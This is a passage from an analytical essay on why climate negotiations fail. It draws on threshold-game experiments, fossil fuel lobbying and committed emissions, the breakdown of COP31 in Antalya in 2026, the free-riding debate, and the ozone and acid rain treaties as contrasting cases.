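Groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe in 18 of 20 games. In each of the two failures, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. Groups that did not know the threshold failed in all 20 of their games. When the researchers spun a wheel to choose the threshold, 16 of these groups had no chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the other four had at most a 20% chance.

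In this game, players did no worse when they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be. This matters for deciding which forecasts to improve, because much of climate economics aims to estimate that damage.

Players also kept their promises less often when they didn't know the threshold. Of those who knew it, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while about four in five of those who didn't know it bought fewer. On average, groups that didn't know the threshold proposed a total of about 167 chips, more than the groups that knew it, and then bought fewer than half that number. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in the 2°C limit and the pledges that fell short of it, but the pattern also fits the simpler explanation that announcing a goal was popular and pursuing it was expensive.

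### How exact the forecast has to be

Scientists are unlikely ever to know a climate threshold exactly, so the practical question is how close is close enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated the widest range of possible thresholds at which players still have a reason to do their share:

widest range = loss from catastrophe / (cost of an expensive chip − its direct return to the buyer)

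In their game this is 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. The experiment, with 500 students, fitted the formula well. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, a range of 10 chips, four groups out of ten made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping. When it lay between 140 and 160, a range of 20 chips, every group failed. (The results for the known threshold and for the range of 100 to 200 match those of 2012, so they probably come from the same games.)

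A small improvement in a forecast can therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on whether it brings the range below the critical width. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 was a large scientific advance by normal standards, but it did not help anyone avoid catastrophe.

Real thresholds are much less certain than this. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets could become unstable between 350 and 550 parts per million of CO2, and the air already holds more than 400. Nobody can convert parts per million into poker chips, but a range that includes the present level and extends far beyond it is imprecise.

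The formula also suggests that cheaper ways of cutting emissions could make a threshold effective without a better forecast. If the expensive chips cost €0.15 instead of €1, the critical width would be 150 chips, and even players who knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 would have a reason to do their share.

### A warning halfway through

In the Magdeburg games, players received all their information at the start. Climate scientists hope to detect an approaching threshold from early-warning signals, such as a system recovering more and more slowly from disturbances. Governments, unlike the players, would get such a warning after years of doing too little.

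*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) simulated this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player began with $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. The group's threshold was either $120 or a random amount between $0 and $240. Groups that missed it lost 90% of the money they had left.

Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90% contributed at least $120, compared with 30% of those that did not. Some groups learned halfway through that the range of possible thresholds had narrowed. Among groups told it was now $84 to $156, 40% reached $120, little different from the 30% without this information. Among groups told it was $108 to $132, 70% did. With only ten groups in each version, the difference between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant.

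A real-world warning might also show that the threshold is closer than anyone thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested this with 750 people recruited online, who played in groups of five, with 25 groups in each version of the game. Each player had 40 tokens, worth £0.50 each, and could contribute up to four per round. In two versions, the groups spent five rounds believing that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned it was close to 150.

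| What the groups knew about the threshold | Reached 100 tokens | Reached 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | |
| 50–150 | 80% | |
| 150 | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100–200 | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50–150, then a warning of 135–165 | About 90% | 28% |
| 50–150, then a warning of 145–155 | 100% | 36% |

Groups that received a warning responded by contributing far more in the second half of the game than groups that did not. But only 36% of them reached 150 tokens, compared with 28% of groups that had faced a threshold of 100 to 200 from the beginning, and that difference could easily be chance.

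The late start explains much of this. A typical warned group had contributed around 60 tokens by the halfway point and needed another 90, but the rules allowed it to give at most 100 more. Almost everyone therefore had to contribute the maximum in almost every remaining round. A country that receives a warning after 20 years of building coal plants faces a similar problem.

Over a third of the groups that knew from the start that the threshold was exactly 150 still missed it. The game's payoffs may explain why. A player who contributes a fair share of 150 gives up 30 of their 40 tokens and keeps 10, while a player who contributes nothing keeps 4 even if the group fails. With a threshold of 100, a fair share leaves 20 tokens, so success is worth much more. Certainty about the threshold was enough when players had to give up half their tokens, but often not when they had to give up three-quarters.

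The experiment also offers some support for the Paris rule that countries renew their pledges. The pledges players made at the start poorly predicted what their groups contributed, but those made halfway through predicted it much better. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that governments should have to submit new pledges whenever scientists issue a precise warning, but they caution that such a warning may come only when the threshold is too close to avoid.

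Earlier experiments found that people contribute more when they fear a threshold they cannot locate than when they expect only gradual damage. The 2°C limit may have helped in this way, even though it is a political benchmark and not a known point of catastrophe.

### What the games leave out

The players in all these games believed the warning because it came from the experimenters, who had set the threshold themselves. Governments have to decide whether to trust a scientific forecast, and most of the policymakers interviewed in Paris trusted it only partly. Players who ignored the danger also lost money within the hour, whereas a government that ignores it may have been out of office for decades when the damage arrives, and much of the harm will fall on people who were not represented at the talks.

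The players also began with the same amount of money and faced the same losses. A very unequal group might have argued about who should contribute more, as countries do. Each player decided for themselves, without having to persuade a parliament or answer to an industry.

Most importantly, no player in these games could profit from failure. In the ten-player Magdeburg game, a player who would earn €20 if the group missed the known threshold of 150 chips would do best to buy none and hope the others fell short. With one such player, the other nine could still reach the threshold by buying 17 chips each, and it would be worth their while. With three, the remaining seven could buy at most 140 chips, so even an exact forecast would not get the group to 150.

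The climate talks are more fragile than this. Under the COP's consensus rule, a country that sells oil can block an agreement by objecting, without needing a majority or secretly holding back its own cuts.

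## How fossil fuel interests grew and how they block agreement

Like the oil exporters, many companies and workers earn their income from fossil fuels. A company or state builds something that lasts for decades, such as a mine or a power station, and jobs and public budgets come to depend on it. A treaty would then destroy much of its value, so the people who would lose out spend money and use political influence to prevent one.

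### A power station before and after it opens

Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a coal plant for $1 billion. The plant would earn $60 million a year more than it costs to run for 40 years. At a discount rate of 5%, those earnings are worth $1.03 billion today, so the company expects to gain $30 million. The government is considering a carbon charge that would cost the plant $50 million a year.

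| When the charge starts | What the company loses | What happens to the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | $30 million | The company never builds it |
| Just after it opens | $858 million | It keeps running |
| When it has 10 years left | $386 million | It keeps running |

Once the company has spent the $1 billion, it will run the plant as long as it earns anything above its running costs. It still earns $10 million a year with the charge, so the plant stays open, but the charge costs the company almost 30 times what it had at stake before it built. The amount at stake shrinks as the plant ages, unless the company builds another one.

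Fossil fuel owners also have allies among the people and governments that benefit from their business. *Indian Railways and Coal* (Puneet Kamboj and Rahul Tongia, 2018) found that coal brought in more than 40% of the railway's freight revenue, and that high freight charges kept passenger fares low. Many train passengers with no connection to mining therefore benefit from coal. Iraq's government gets about 90% of its revenue from oil. *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (Gregor Semieniuk and colleagues, 2022) estimated that stricter climate policy could wipe out more than $1 trillion of future profits from oil and gas production. Most of that loss would fall on private investors in rich countries, many of whom own the shares through pension funds.

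Researchers can measure how much of this equipment already exists by adding up the CO2 it will release before it wears out, known as committed emissions. Steven Davis and colleagues put the total at 496 billion tonnes in *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* (2010). Dan Tong, Davis and colleagues put it at 658 billion tonnes, 41% of it in China, in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (2019). Power plants that companies had planned or begun to build would add another 188 billion. At the time, the world could emit only 420 to 580 billion tonnes more and still have a reasonable chance of staying below 1.5°C.

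The IPCC gave almost the same totals in 2022. Friedlingstein and colleagues estimate that the amount that can still be emitted has shrunk much faster, to about 170 billion tonnes at the start of 2026 for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C.

Tong and colleagues assumed that power stations would run for about 40 years, as they have in the past. Other assumptions about lifetimes and running hours gave totals from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes. Governments could avoid much of the total by closing plants early, so these figures are not forecasts. They are more useful as a measure of how much property a strict treaty would make worthless.

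### Owners on both sides

In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale explain climate politics as a conflict between two groups of asset owners. Owners of assets that speed up climate change, such as oil fields and coal plants, lose if governments act, while owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property, lose if governments do not. Both groups are defending their wealth and the political power that comes with it, so Colgan, Green and Hale expect the conflict to become more bitter as the losses approach.

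The theory helps to explain why the owners of coal plants and oil fields have mostly won so far. They know that a climate law would hurt them soon after it passed, whereas many owners of property threatened by climate change do not yet know that they will lose it. Colgan and colleagues expect the balance of power to shift as floods and fires destroy the value of more property and climate policy weakens fossil fuel companies.

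That shift may be slower than they expect. The owner of a seaside house can demand a sea wall or cheap insurance instead of an emissions cut, and a sea wall protects the house whatever other countries do. Low-lying island states have fewer alternatives and have pressed for emissions cuts since the talks began.

In this theory, better forecasts are useful to both sides. A homeowner can use a forecast to anticipate flooding, and an oil company can use the same forecast to anticipate regulation, but the oil company is usually better placed to act on it.

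### What companies did with accurate forecasts

Exxon's scientists forecast global warming accurately. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared later temperatures with the projections that company scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the test, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. The average projected warming was 0.20°C a decade, close to what happened. The scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years.

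Exxon's public message differed from its own research. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2017), Supran and Oreskes compared the company's internal documents and scientific papers with the opinion pieces it paid to run in *The New York Times*. Among those that took a position, about four-fifths of the internal documents and of the scientific papers accepted that humans were warming the planet, while about four-fifths of the paid pieces expressed doubt. ExxonMobil replied that the researchers had picked statements selectively and that the company had published its climate research openly.

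The second part of that defence is largely true, and it makes the case more relevant to AI coordination tools. Exxon did not keep the science from governments, and Charney's group had already summarised it for the White House in 1979. Exxon had the same information as governments and spent money to make the public less sure of it. Nobody can say how much difference this made, since many Americans had other reasons to reject climate policy.

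Other companies lobbied together against binding limits through the Global Climate Coalition, which American oil, coal, car and manufacturing interests founded in 1989. The coalition also sent representatives to the UN talks. In 1995 its own science committee conceded, in a draft primer for members, that the scientific basis for human influence on climate was "well established and cannot be denied". The committee also examined climate sceptics' main theories and found them unconvincing, but the coalition removed that part before distributing the primer, as Andrew Revkin reported in *The New York Times* in 2009.

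The coalition's most effective argument, which did not depend on doubting the science, was that a treaty without limits for China and India would hurt American workers and achieve little. In July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any such treaty. Four years later, a State Department official's briefing notes for a meeting with the coalition included the line that President Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part based on input from you". This is weak evidence of influence, because officials have reason to flatter lobbyists and Bush needed little persuading after the Senate vote. By then BP, Shell and Ford had left the coalition, which closed in 2002.

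### Thirteen percentage points

Researchers can rarely measure what lobbying achieved, because a bill that fails might have failed anyway. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode made the most careful attempt in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019). They studied the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped most American emissions and let companies trade permits. The House of Representatives passed it by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, six months before the Copenhagen conference, but the Senate never voted on it.

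Meng and Rode first estimated what each listed company stood to gain or lose from such a law. They did this by tracking how its share price moved when the odds changed in an online betting market on whether Congress would pass one. They then compared these estimates with what the companies spent on lobbying. Companies and other groups spent more than $700 million in all, some of it in favour of the bill.

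Lobbying by companies that expected to lose was more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain. Together, the two sides' lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by an estimated 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42%. The researchers put the expected cost to the world at $60 billion, which implies that the bill was worth about $460 billion. The owner of the power station in the example would have had good reason to contribute, because cutting the chance of an $858 million loss by 13 points is worth $112 million to it.

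The estimate depends on a betting market with little trading and on a model of how lobbying works, so the true figure could easily be 5 or 25 percentage points rather than 13. If the estimate is roughly right, lobbying seriously hurt the bill's chances but doesn't fully explain its failure, because even without lobbying the bill would have had little better than an even chance of passing.

The bill gave away most of the early permits, many of them to electricity companies, as in effect a transfer to buy off the losers. Meng and Rode think a more careful distribution of permits could have reduced the opposition further. Better models of who loses and how much would help with that, so information can be useful even in a fight over interests.

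Robert Brulle counted more than $2 billion spent on lobbying Congress about climate change between 2000 and 2016 (*The climate lobby*, 2018). Fossil fuel, electricity and transport companies outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

### How a few countries can stop the rest

A government that its own industry has won over can then use the COP's consensus rule to stop other governments.

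Consensus is hard to reach even when almost everyone is willing. If each of 198 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99¹⁹⁸, or about 14%. If a three-quarters majority were enough, the text would almost certainly pass. Real governments negotiate in groups and trade favours, so their decisions are not independent, but the chair still has to satisfy the least willing of them.

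Oil exporters, led by Saudi Arabia, were prominent among the opponents of a voting rule in the 1990s. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed letting a three-quarters majority decide as a last resort, but that proposal also needed consensus to advance and did not get it.

The veto is more useful to rich and powerful countries than to poor and weak ones. De Pryck, Viola and colleagues (2025), in *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, note that poor countries send small delegations, which cannot follow every parallel meeting and tire sooner when talks run through the night. Chairs have also ignored objections from weak countries. At Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the conference declared a set of decisions adopted while Bolivia was still objecting. She probably would not have done this if the objection had come from Saudi Arabia or the United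 States.

Oil exporters are not the only countries that obstruct agreement. De Pryck and colleagues find that most large emitters, including the EU, have at times held positions that could count as obstructive. They distinguish attacks on the substance, such as keeping a subject out of the text, from attacks on the procedure, such as disputes over the agenda that use up days. A country that delays talks well enough may never need to argue about the substance.

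Governments can also affect how the science is summarized for them, because they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and this too works by consensus. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fought the finding on human influence on the climate for hours. The scientists had called the influence "appreciable", and the meeting settled on "discernible". In 2014, governments cut a summary's figures on emissions growth in countries grouped by income, because the grouping might have implied which countries should do more.

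These edits have limits, because the authors can refuse a sentence that contradicts the underlying chapters, and the full chapters remain public. Approving the text also commits governments to it, which makes it harder for them to disown the science later, though some have tried. At the 2018 conference in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait objected to a text that would have "welcomed" the report on 1.5°C of warming that the COP had asked the IPCC to write.

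### The collapse in Antalya

The dispute that sank the Antalya pact in November 2026 began a year earlier in Belém, where 29 countries signed a letter asking for a roadmap away from fossil fuels. According to Perry World House's *Reflections from COP30*, press reports said more than 80 countries supported the roadmap, but several producers called it a "red line". Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records that Brazil promised to write one itself, along with another on deforestation, and to report back in Antalya. At preparatory talks in Bonn in June 2026, many countries complained of "coordinated attacks" on science by those with fossil fuel interests, according to Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026).

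Turkey hosted COP31 and Australia ran the negotiations. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan announced two huge new Turkish oilfields in his opening speech. Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed any mention of fossil fuels, so Turkey and Australia proposed a pact that would support electrification without mentioning them. This seemed to satisfy Saudi Arabia, according to allAfrica's *How Did the COP31 Climate Agreement Fall Apart* (2026).

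The final draft described in *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal while acknowledging that temperatures would pass it within years, and warned that the remaining carbon budget was shrinking fast. It set the target of 35% electricity by 2035 and called for capturing billions of tonnes of CO2. It did not repeat the 2023 call to move away from fossil fuels, and it dropped an earlier version's link between the electricity target and the growth of renewable energy.

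The EU and others rejected the draft on the afternoon of Sunday 22 November, two days after COP31 was due to end. *COP31 climate talks break down as EU and others reject deal* (McFarlane and Hobson, 2026) quotes the conference's Turkish president, Murat Kurum, as saying, "We recognise that there is no consensus on this document." His Australian colleague, Chris Bowen, blamed "unbridgeable red lines", according to Al-Monitor's *Climate talks collapse in chaotic end to COP31* (2026).

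There are two main accounts of whose red lines did the damage.

In one account, a small group of oil exporters obstructed the conference. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a briefing by its research service, describes a coalition of OPEC members led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, that blocked any language on fossil fuels and any reference to clean energy in the electricity target. More than 130 countries, in this account, then refused a text that left out the main cause of climate change. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, called the outcome "a step backwards on science and ambition", according to The Brussels Times' *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels* (2026).

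In the other account, the EU blocked a pact that most developing countries would have accepted. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, report that negotiators saw no new texts between Thursday and the early hours of Sunday. On Saturday evening the EU and some small island and poor countries told the presidency that they would reject any outcome without the Brazilian roadmap. The EU said 130 countries supported it. Other developing countries then met the presidency to insist that a formal decision should contain only what everyone accepted, and that a voluntary roadmap did not qualify. One negotiator called the EU's position hypocritical because European countries had been turning to Africa for gas.

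Many of these countries had their own complaints about the pact, mainly over money and the EU's carbon border charge, but were willing to adopt it. Carbon Brief also reported on 23 November that developing countries widely criticised the lack of progress on finance, including indecision over a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change.

The number 130 is doubtful. Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries in the groups that opposed the EU's demand. Together with 130 supporters, that would be more countries than the convention has. But the groups overlap, and a group's position does not always reflect every member's view, as one negotiator warned the presidency. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) says at least 32 countries rejected the final text. The EU's 27 members, Britain, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize already make 32. The figure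 of 130 probably refers to countries that sympathized with the EU's demand, and the figure of 32 to those known to have refused the text.

Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports a third account, from unnamed Turkish officials in the presidency. They said they had tried three compromise texts, and that Saudi Arabia accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier COP decisions, but the EU then objected to the trade provisions. If this is true, the EU deserves most of the blame. But the officials were defending a conference that had just failed under their management, and the draft that reached the floor contained no such reference.

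Who was being unreasonable depends on what the EU demanded. If it wanted only the 2023 wording, it was asking the others to repeat something they had already accepted, and Saudi Arabia and Russia were going back on it. If it insisted on the roadmap, as Chatterjee and Kung's sources say, it was demanding something new that the COP had refused a year before. The EU's public statements mention the missing reference to the transition, which suggests it wanted only the 2023 wording, but it may have demanded more in private.

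The pact was an optional political statement, known as a "cover" text, and would not have bound anyone to burn less fuel. The conference adopted decisions on 36 other items without it. Nearly 200 governments still spent two extra days trying to agree on whether to repeat a phrase, and failed. The draft acknowledged that warming would soon pass 1.5°C, so they did not lack a forecast.

Countries were more flexible outside the formal talks. India, Germany and Nigeria backed Brazil's roadmap as a voluntary document. India did so even though it belongs to the Like-Minded Developing Countries, one of the groups that did not want the roadmap in the pact. A government can support a plan it is free to ignore but oppose putting it in a text that other governments might later use against it.

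### Free-riding or conflict at home

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that the main struggle over climate policy takes place inside each country, between those who would gain from it and those who would lose. They challenge the view, held by Nordhaus and many other economists, that climate policy is weak because countries free-ride on each other's efforts. The quarrel in Antalya, by contrast, looks like a contest between countries with different things to lose.

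Aklin and Mildenberger reason that if governments mainly feared free-riders, they would match what other countries did, but the two find little sign of this. The EU went ahead with Kyoto after the United States had abandoned it, and started a carbon market in 2005. Elsewhere, policy has often changed when a different party took office, even though other countries were doing the same as before.

Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg (2023) replied in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* that the standard theory does not predict this kind of matching. A pure free-rider, like each of the ten identical countries, gains by not cutting emissions whatever the others do, so it would ignore their choices. Matching appears only when countries try to reward and punish one another over time. The lack of matching is therefore evidence against that version of the free-riding theory, but not against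 the simplest version.

Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, found a test that applies to the simple version. A country that cares only about its own people should set its carbon price at

carbon price = population × harm that one more tonne does to each person

In their basic model, the harm per person is the same everywhere, so a country's carbon price should rise in proportion to its population. India has about 130 times as many people as Sweden, so by that logic it should charge about 130 times as much for a tonne of CO2. In 2020, Sweden had one of the highest carbon taxes in the world and India had no national carbon price.

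Comparing two countries proves little, since Sweden is also much richer. The researchers compared carbon prices around the world in 2020, adjusting for income, expected climate damage and other differences. They found no sign that larger countries set higher prices, and concluded that the data do not support free-riding as the main cause of weak policy.

Carbon prices are an imperfect measure, because some governments rely on regulations and subsidies instead. The test also cannot rule out that free-riding keeps prices too low in every country while domestic politics determines which countries have the lowest.

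Expert opinion is consistent with the test's result. Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey by Ulrike Kornek and others (2020) of people involved in the UN talks and the IPCC. Respondents ranked opposition from special interests, such as polluting industries, as the most important obstacle to climate policy, and fewer of them gave much weight to free-riding than to most other obstacles. These are informed opinions about causes, but people who spend their careers in the talks may prefer to blame industry rather than the governments they work with.

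The evidence from ordinary voters is mixed. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2014) found that most people's support for cutting emissions did not depend on whether other countries cut theirs. But *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) found that support for a treaty rose with the number of countries taking part.

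It is hard to separate the effect of fossil fuel interests from the effect of free-riding, because companies use the fear of free-riding to protect their profits. To protect its members' profits, the Global Climate Coalition fought Kyoto by warning voters that China would free-ride. A senator who voted for the 1997 resolution might have feared Chinese competition, coal companies in his own state, or both, and we can't tell which from his vote.

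The evidence suggests that domestic conflict explains better than free-riding why some countries do much more than others. Free-riding still explains why the countries that do act stop well short of what would be best for the world. The two problems need different remedies. Penalties such as Nordhaus's tariffs are meant to deter free-riders, whereas a government facing angry steelworkers needs a way to compensate them or protect them from untaxed imports.

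Information matters more in one study than in the rest of this evidence. Sebastian Levi and colleagues (2020) compared carbon prices in more than 200 countries and smaller jurisdictions. Good government and public belief in climate change were the best predictors of a high price, and heavy use of fossil fuels was a major barrier. Belief may partly result from the politics, since people in coal regions have reasons to doubt climate change, but the finding fits the idea that persuading the public can help where fossil fuel interests are weak enough to defeat.

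### What grew after 1990, and where

Climate policy is hard to use as a warning about delay, because the fossil fuel industry was already rich and politically experienced before the first climate conference met. Fossil fuels supplied about four-fifths of the world's energy in 1990 and supply about the same share now. Governments have never negotiated climate policy without an entrenched industry, so nobody can compare talks before entrenchment with talks after it.

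The total also roughly doubled for some fuels and shifted between countries, which allows some partial comparisons. The shift is clearest in coal. The figures below are rounded from national and International Energy Agency statistics.

| Coal mined (million tonnes) | 1990 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,100 | 4,800 |
| India | 220 | 1,100 |
| Indonesia | 10 | 840 |
| United States | 930 | 460 |
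| Germany | 430 | 90 |
| Britain | 90 | Under 1 |
| World | 4,700 | 9,000 |

Indonesia's coal industry was tiny when the talks began and is now one of the largest in the world. American coal mining halved, but oil and gas more than replaced it as a political force. In De Pryck and colleagues' lists of the ten largest fossil fuel exporters, the United States is absent for 1990–2006 and ranks sixth for 2007–2023. American oil production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to about 13 million in 2024, mostly because companies learned to extract oil from shale. A treaty in 1997 would have threatened far fewer shale wells.

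At Kyoto, before China had built most of its coal plants, it and India helped to defeat a proposal that would have allowed developing countries to take on emissions limits voluntarily. The record therefore does not support the idea that China would have accepted binding limits if other countries had pressed harder in the 1990s. China expected to grow, and a government can defend industries it plans to build as firmly as those it already has. In 2014, when its emissions were three times as high as at the time of Kyoto, China announced that they would peak around 2030. That pledge was easier to make because it was voluntary, and by then China also had choking air pollution and a growing clean energy industry.

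Britain changed in the opposite direction. Its governments closed most of the country's coal mines in the 1980s and 1990s for reasons that had little to do with the climate. In 2008, when few miners were left to object, the House of Commons passed a law setting a binding target for 2050 by 463 votes to 3. The last coal power station closed in 2024. Britain still had a large oil and gas industry when it passed the law, so the decline of coal cannot be the whole reason. But it is easier to pass a law against an industry that has already lost most of its workers and their votes. Most countries in the upper half of the table have moved the other way.

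## Ozone, acid rain and seabed mining, where models did help

Information has a better record in some other negotiations. Science deserves some of the credit it gets for the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as computer models do for the agreements on acid rain and seabed mining. *Climate Treaties and Models* (Parson 1994), a background paper for the US Congress, described the acid rain and seabed models as clear successes that the climate talks might copy. But the conditions for the ozone and acid rain treaties were unusually favourable, and no mine ever operated under the seabed terms.

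### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up to the ozone layer and release chlorine that destroys it. An executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the idea was "purely speculative". Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

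| Date | Science | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| 1979–1984 | The US National Academy of Sciences lowers its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from 16.5% to 2–4% | The United States and Europe disagree about limits |
| March 1985 | | Vienna Convention, with no limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | British scientists report that ozone over Antarctica has fallen by about 40% | |
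| 1986 | An international review finds that growing CFC use would cause large losses | DuPont supports an international limit |
| September 1987 | The cause of the Antarctic "hole" is still in dispute | Montreal Protocol, which halves CFCs by 1998 |
| March 1988 | A NASA panel concludes that CFCs are the main cause | DuPont promises to stop making CFCs |
| June 1990 | | Governments agree to end CFC use by 2000 |

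When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, researchers were still flying aircraft through the ozone hole to find out what caused it. Models had not predicted the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates left it out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. A history cited in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) gives the hole much more weight because it alarmed the public. Both accounts may be right, but governments clearly signed without waiting for proof.

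The first cuts in CFCs were cheap. American shoppers had already more than halved their purchases of aerosol sprays before the US ban, and other propellants worked well enough. In 1983 the United States proposed that other countries copy its ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. European governments refused. CFC exports mattered to Britain's trade, and the British producer Imperial Chemical Industries strongly influenced its government.

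DuPont changed its position in 1986, after it made progress on substitutes. Sunstein considers its motives unclear. The company may have worried about its reputation, and it probably expected to do better than foreign rivals in a market for new chemicals. It also had little to lose, since CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales and were not very profitable.

DuPont's next step is the best evidence that the science itself mattered. In early March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The NASA panel reported on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Exxon's scientists had also given their company accurate forecasts, but oil made up far more of Exxon's sales than the 2% that CFCs made up of DuPont's.

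### What the United States stood to gain

In 1987 officials in Ronald Reagan's administration disagreed about how far to cut CFCs. The EPA wanted deep cuts, but the budget office was sceptical. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument by finding that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost. The EPA's own estimates, in billions of 1985 dollars, were as follows.

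| | All countries join the protocol | The United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Cost to the United States | 21 | 21 |

In the example with ten identical countries, a country that cuts emissions alone loses $4 billion. The United States, by contrast, expected to gain $1,352 billion by cutting CFCs alone, so it had no reason to free-ride. It still wanted other countries to join, because its own cuts would mostly have delayed the damage. The EPA projected that by 2100 the ozone layer would shrink by 50% without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the treaty.

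These figures depend on forecasts of deaths up to 2165 and on a low discount rate, so they are no more certain than the social cost of carbon. But the benefit of acting alone could have been 60 times smaller and still have covered the cost.

Sunstein argues that such calculations explain why the United States led on ozone and resisted on climate, while European governments did roughly the reverse. A better understanding of science on one side could not easily explain that reversal. Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objected that the comparison plays down the differences between the two problems and relies too heavily on cost-benefit analysis. Magraw is right that the problems differ, but the differences make ozone an even weaker precedent for climate.

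### Keeping the other countries in

The United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95%, and European governments wanted only a freeze. They compromised on a 50% cut. Poorer countries had less reason to agree, since they used few CFCs and wanted more refrigerators. Many also expected smaller benefits, because skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90% of the CFCs.

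The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years and required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members, a penalty like the one Nordhaus later proposed for climate clubs. China and India still stayed out. In 1990 the members created a fund with a budget of up to $240 million for its first three years, with part of the money depending on China and India joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays for work that reduces a country's use of the chemicals, such as converting a refrigerator factory. These payments are much closer to the transfers in economists' treaty models than most climate finance is.

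The treaty also made later discoveries easier to use. Expert panels review the science regularly, and members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, which binds everyone. In practice they have reached consensus, but a country that objects knows it could be outvoted. The climate convention has no such vote. Since 1987 the members of the Montreal Protocol have eliminated nearly all production of the chemicals it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

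### How RAINS calculated a cheaper sulphur treaty

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and other pollutants dissolve in clouds, and it often falls in a different country from the one that emitted the pollutants. European governments began to cooperate on the problem in 1979. In 1985 many of them agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30% from the 1980 level by 1993. Britain, one of the largest emitters, did not join. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that the governments reached this agreement without an integrated model.

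An equal percentage cut is easy to negotiate but wasteful, because some sulphur falls on soils that can neutralise it. For the next treaty, negotiators used RAINS, a model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, describe how it works. Both of them led the institute's work on it. The model combines four kinds of information:

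1. Each country's fuel use and industry, which determine its emissions.
2. The cost of reducing those emissions, for example by fitting filters to power stations.
3. Wind and weather, which determine where each country's pollution lands.
4. The critical load of each area, which is the most acid its soil or lakes can take each year without long-term damage.

Users can enter a set of cuts and see the cost and the damage. They can also choose an environmental target, and the model searches for the cheapest set of cuts that meets it.

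Suppose countries X and Y each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. A forest receives 40% of X's emissions and 10% of Y's, or 50,000 tonnes in all, but its critical load is 30,000. Preventing a tonne of emissions costs €2,000 in X and €1,000 in Y.

| Plan | X pays | Y pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut by 40% | €80 million | €40 million | €120 million |
| X cuts by 50%, Y does nothing | €100 million | Nothing | €100 million |

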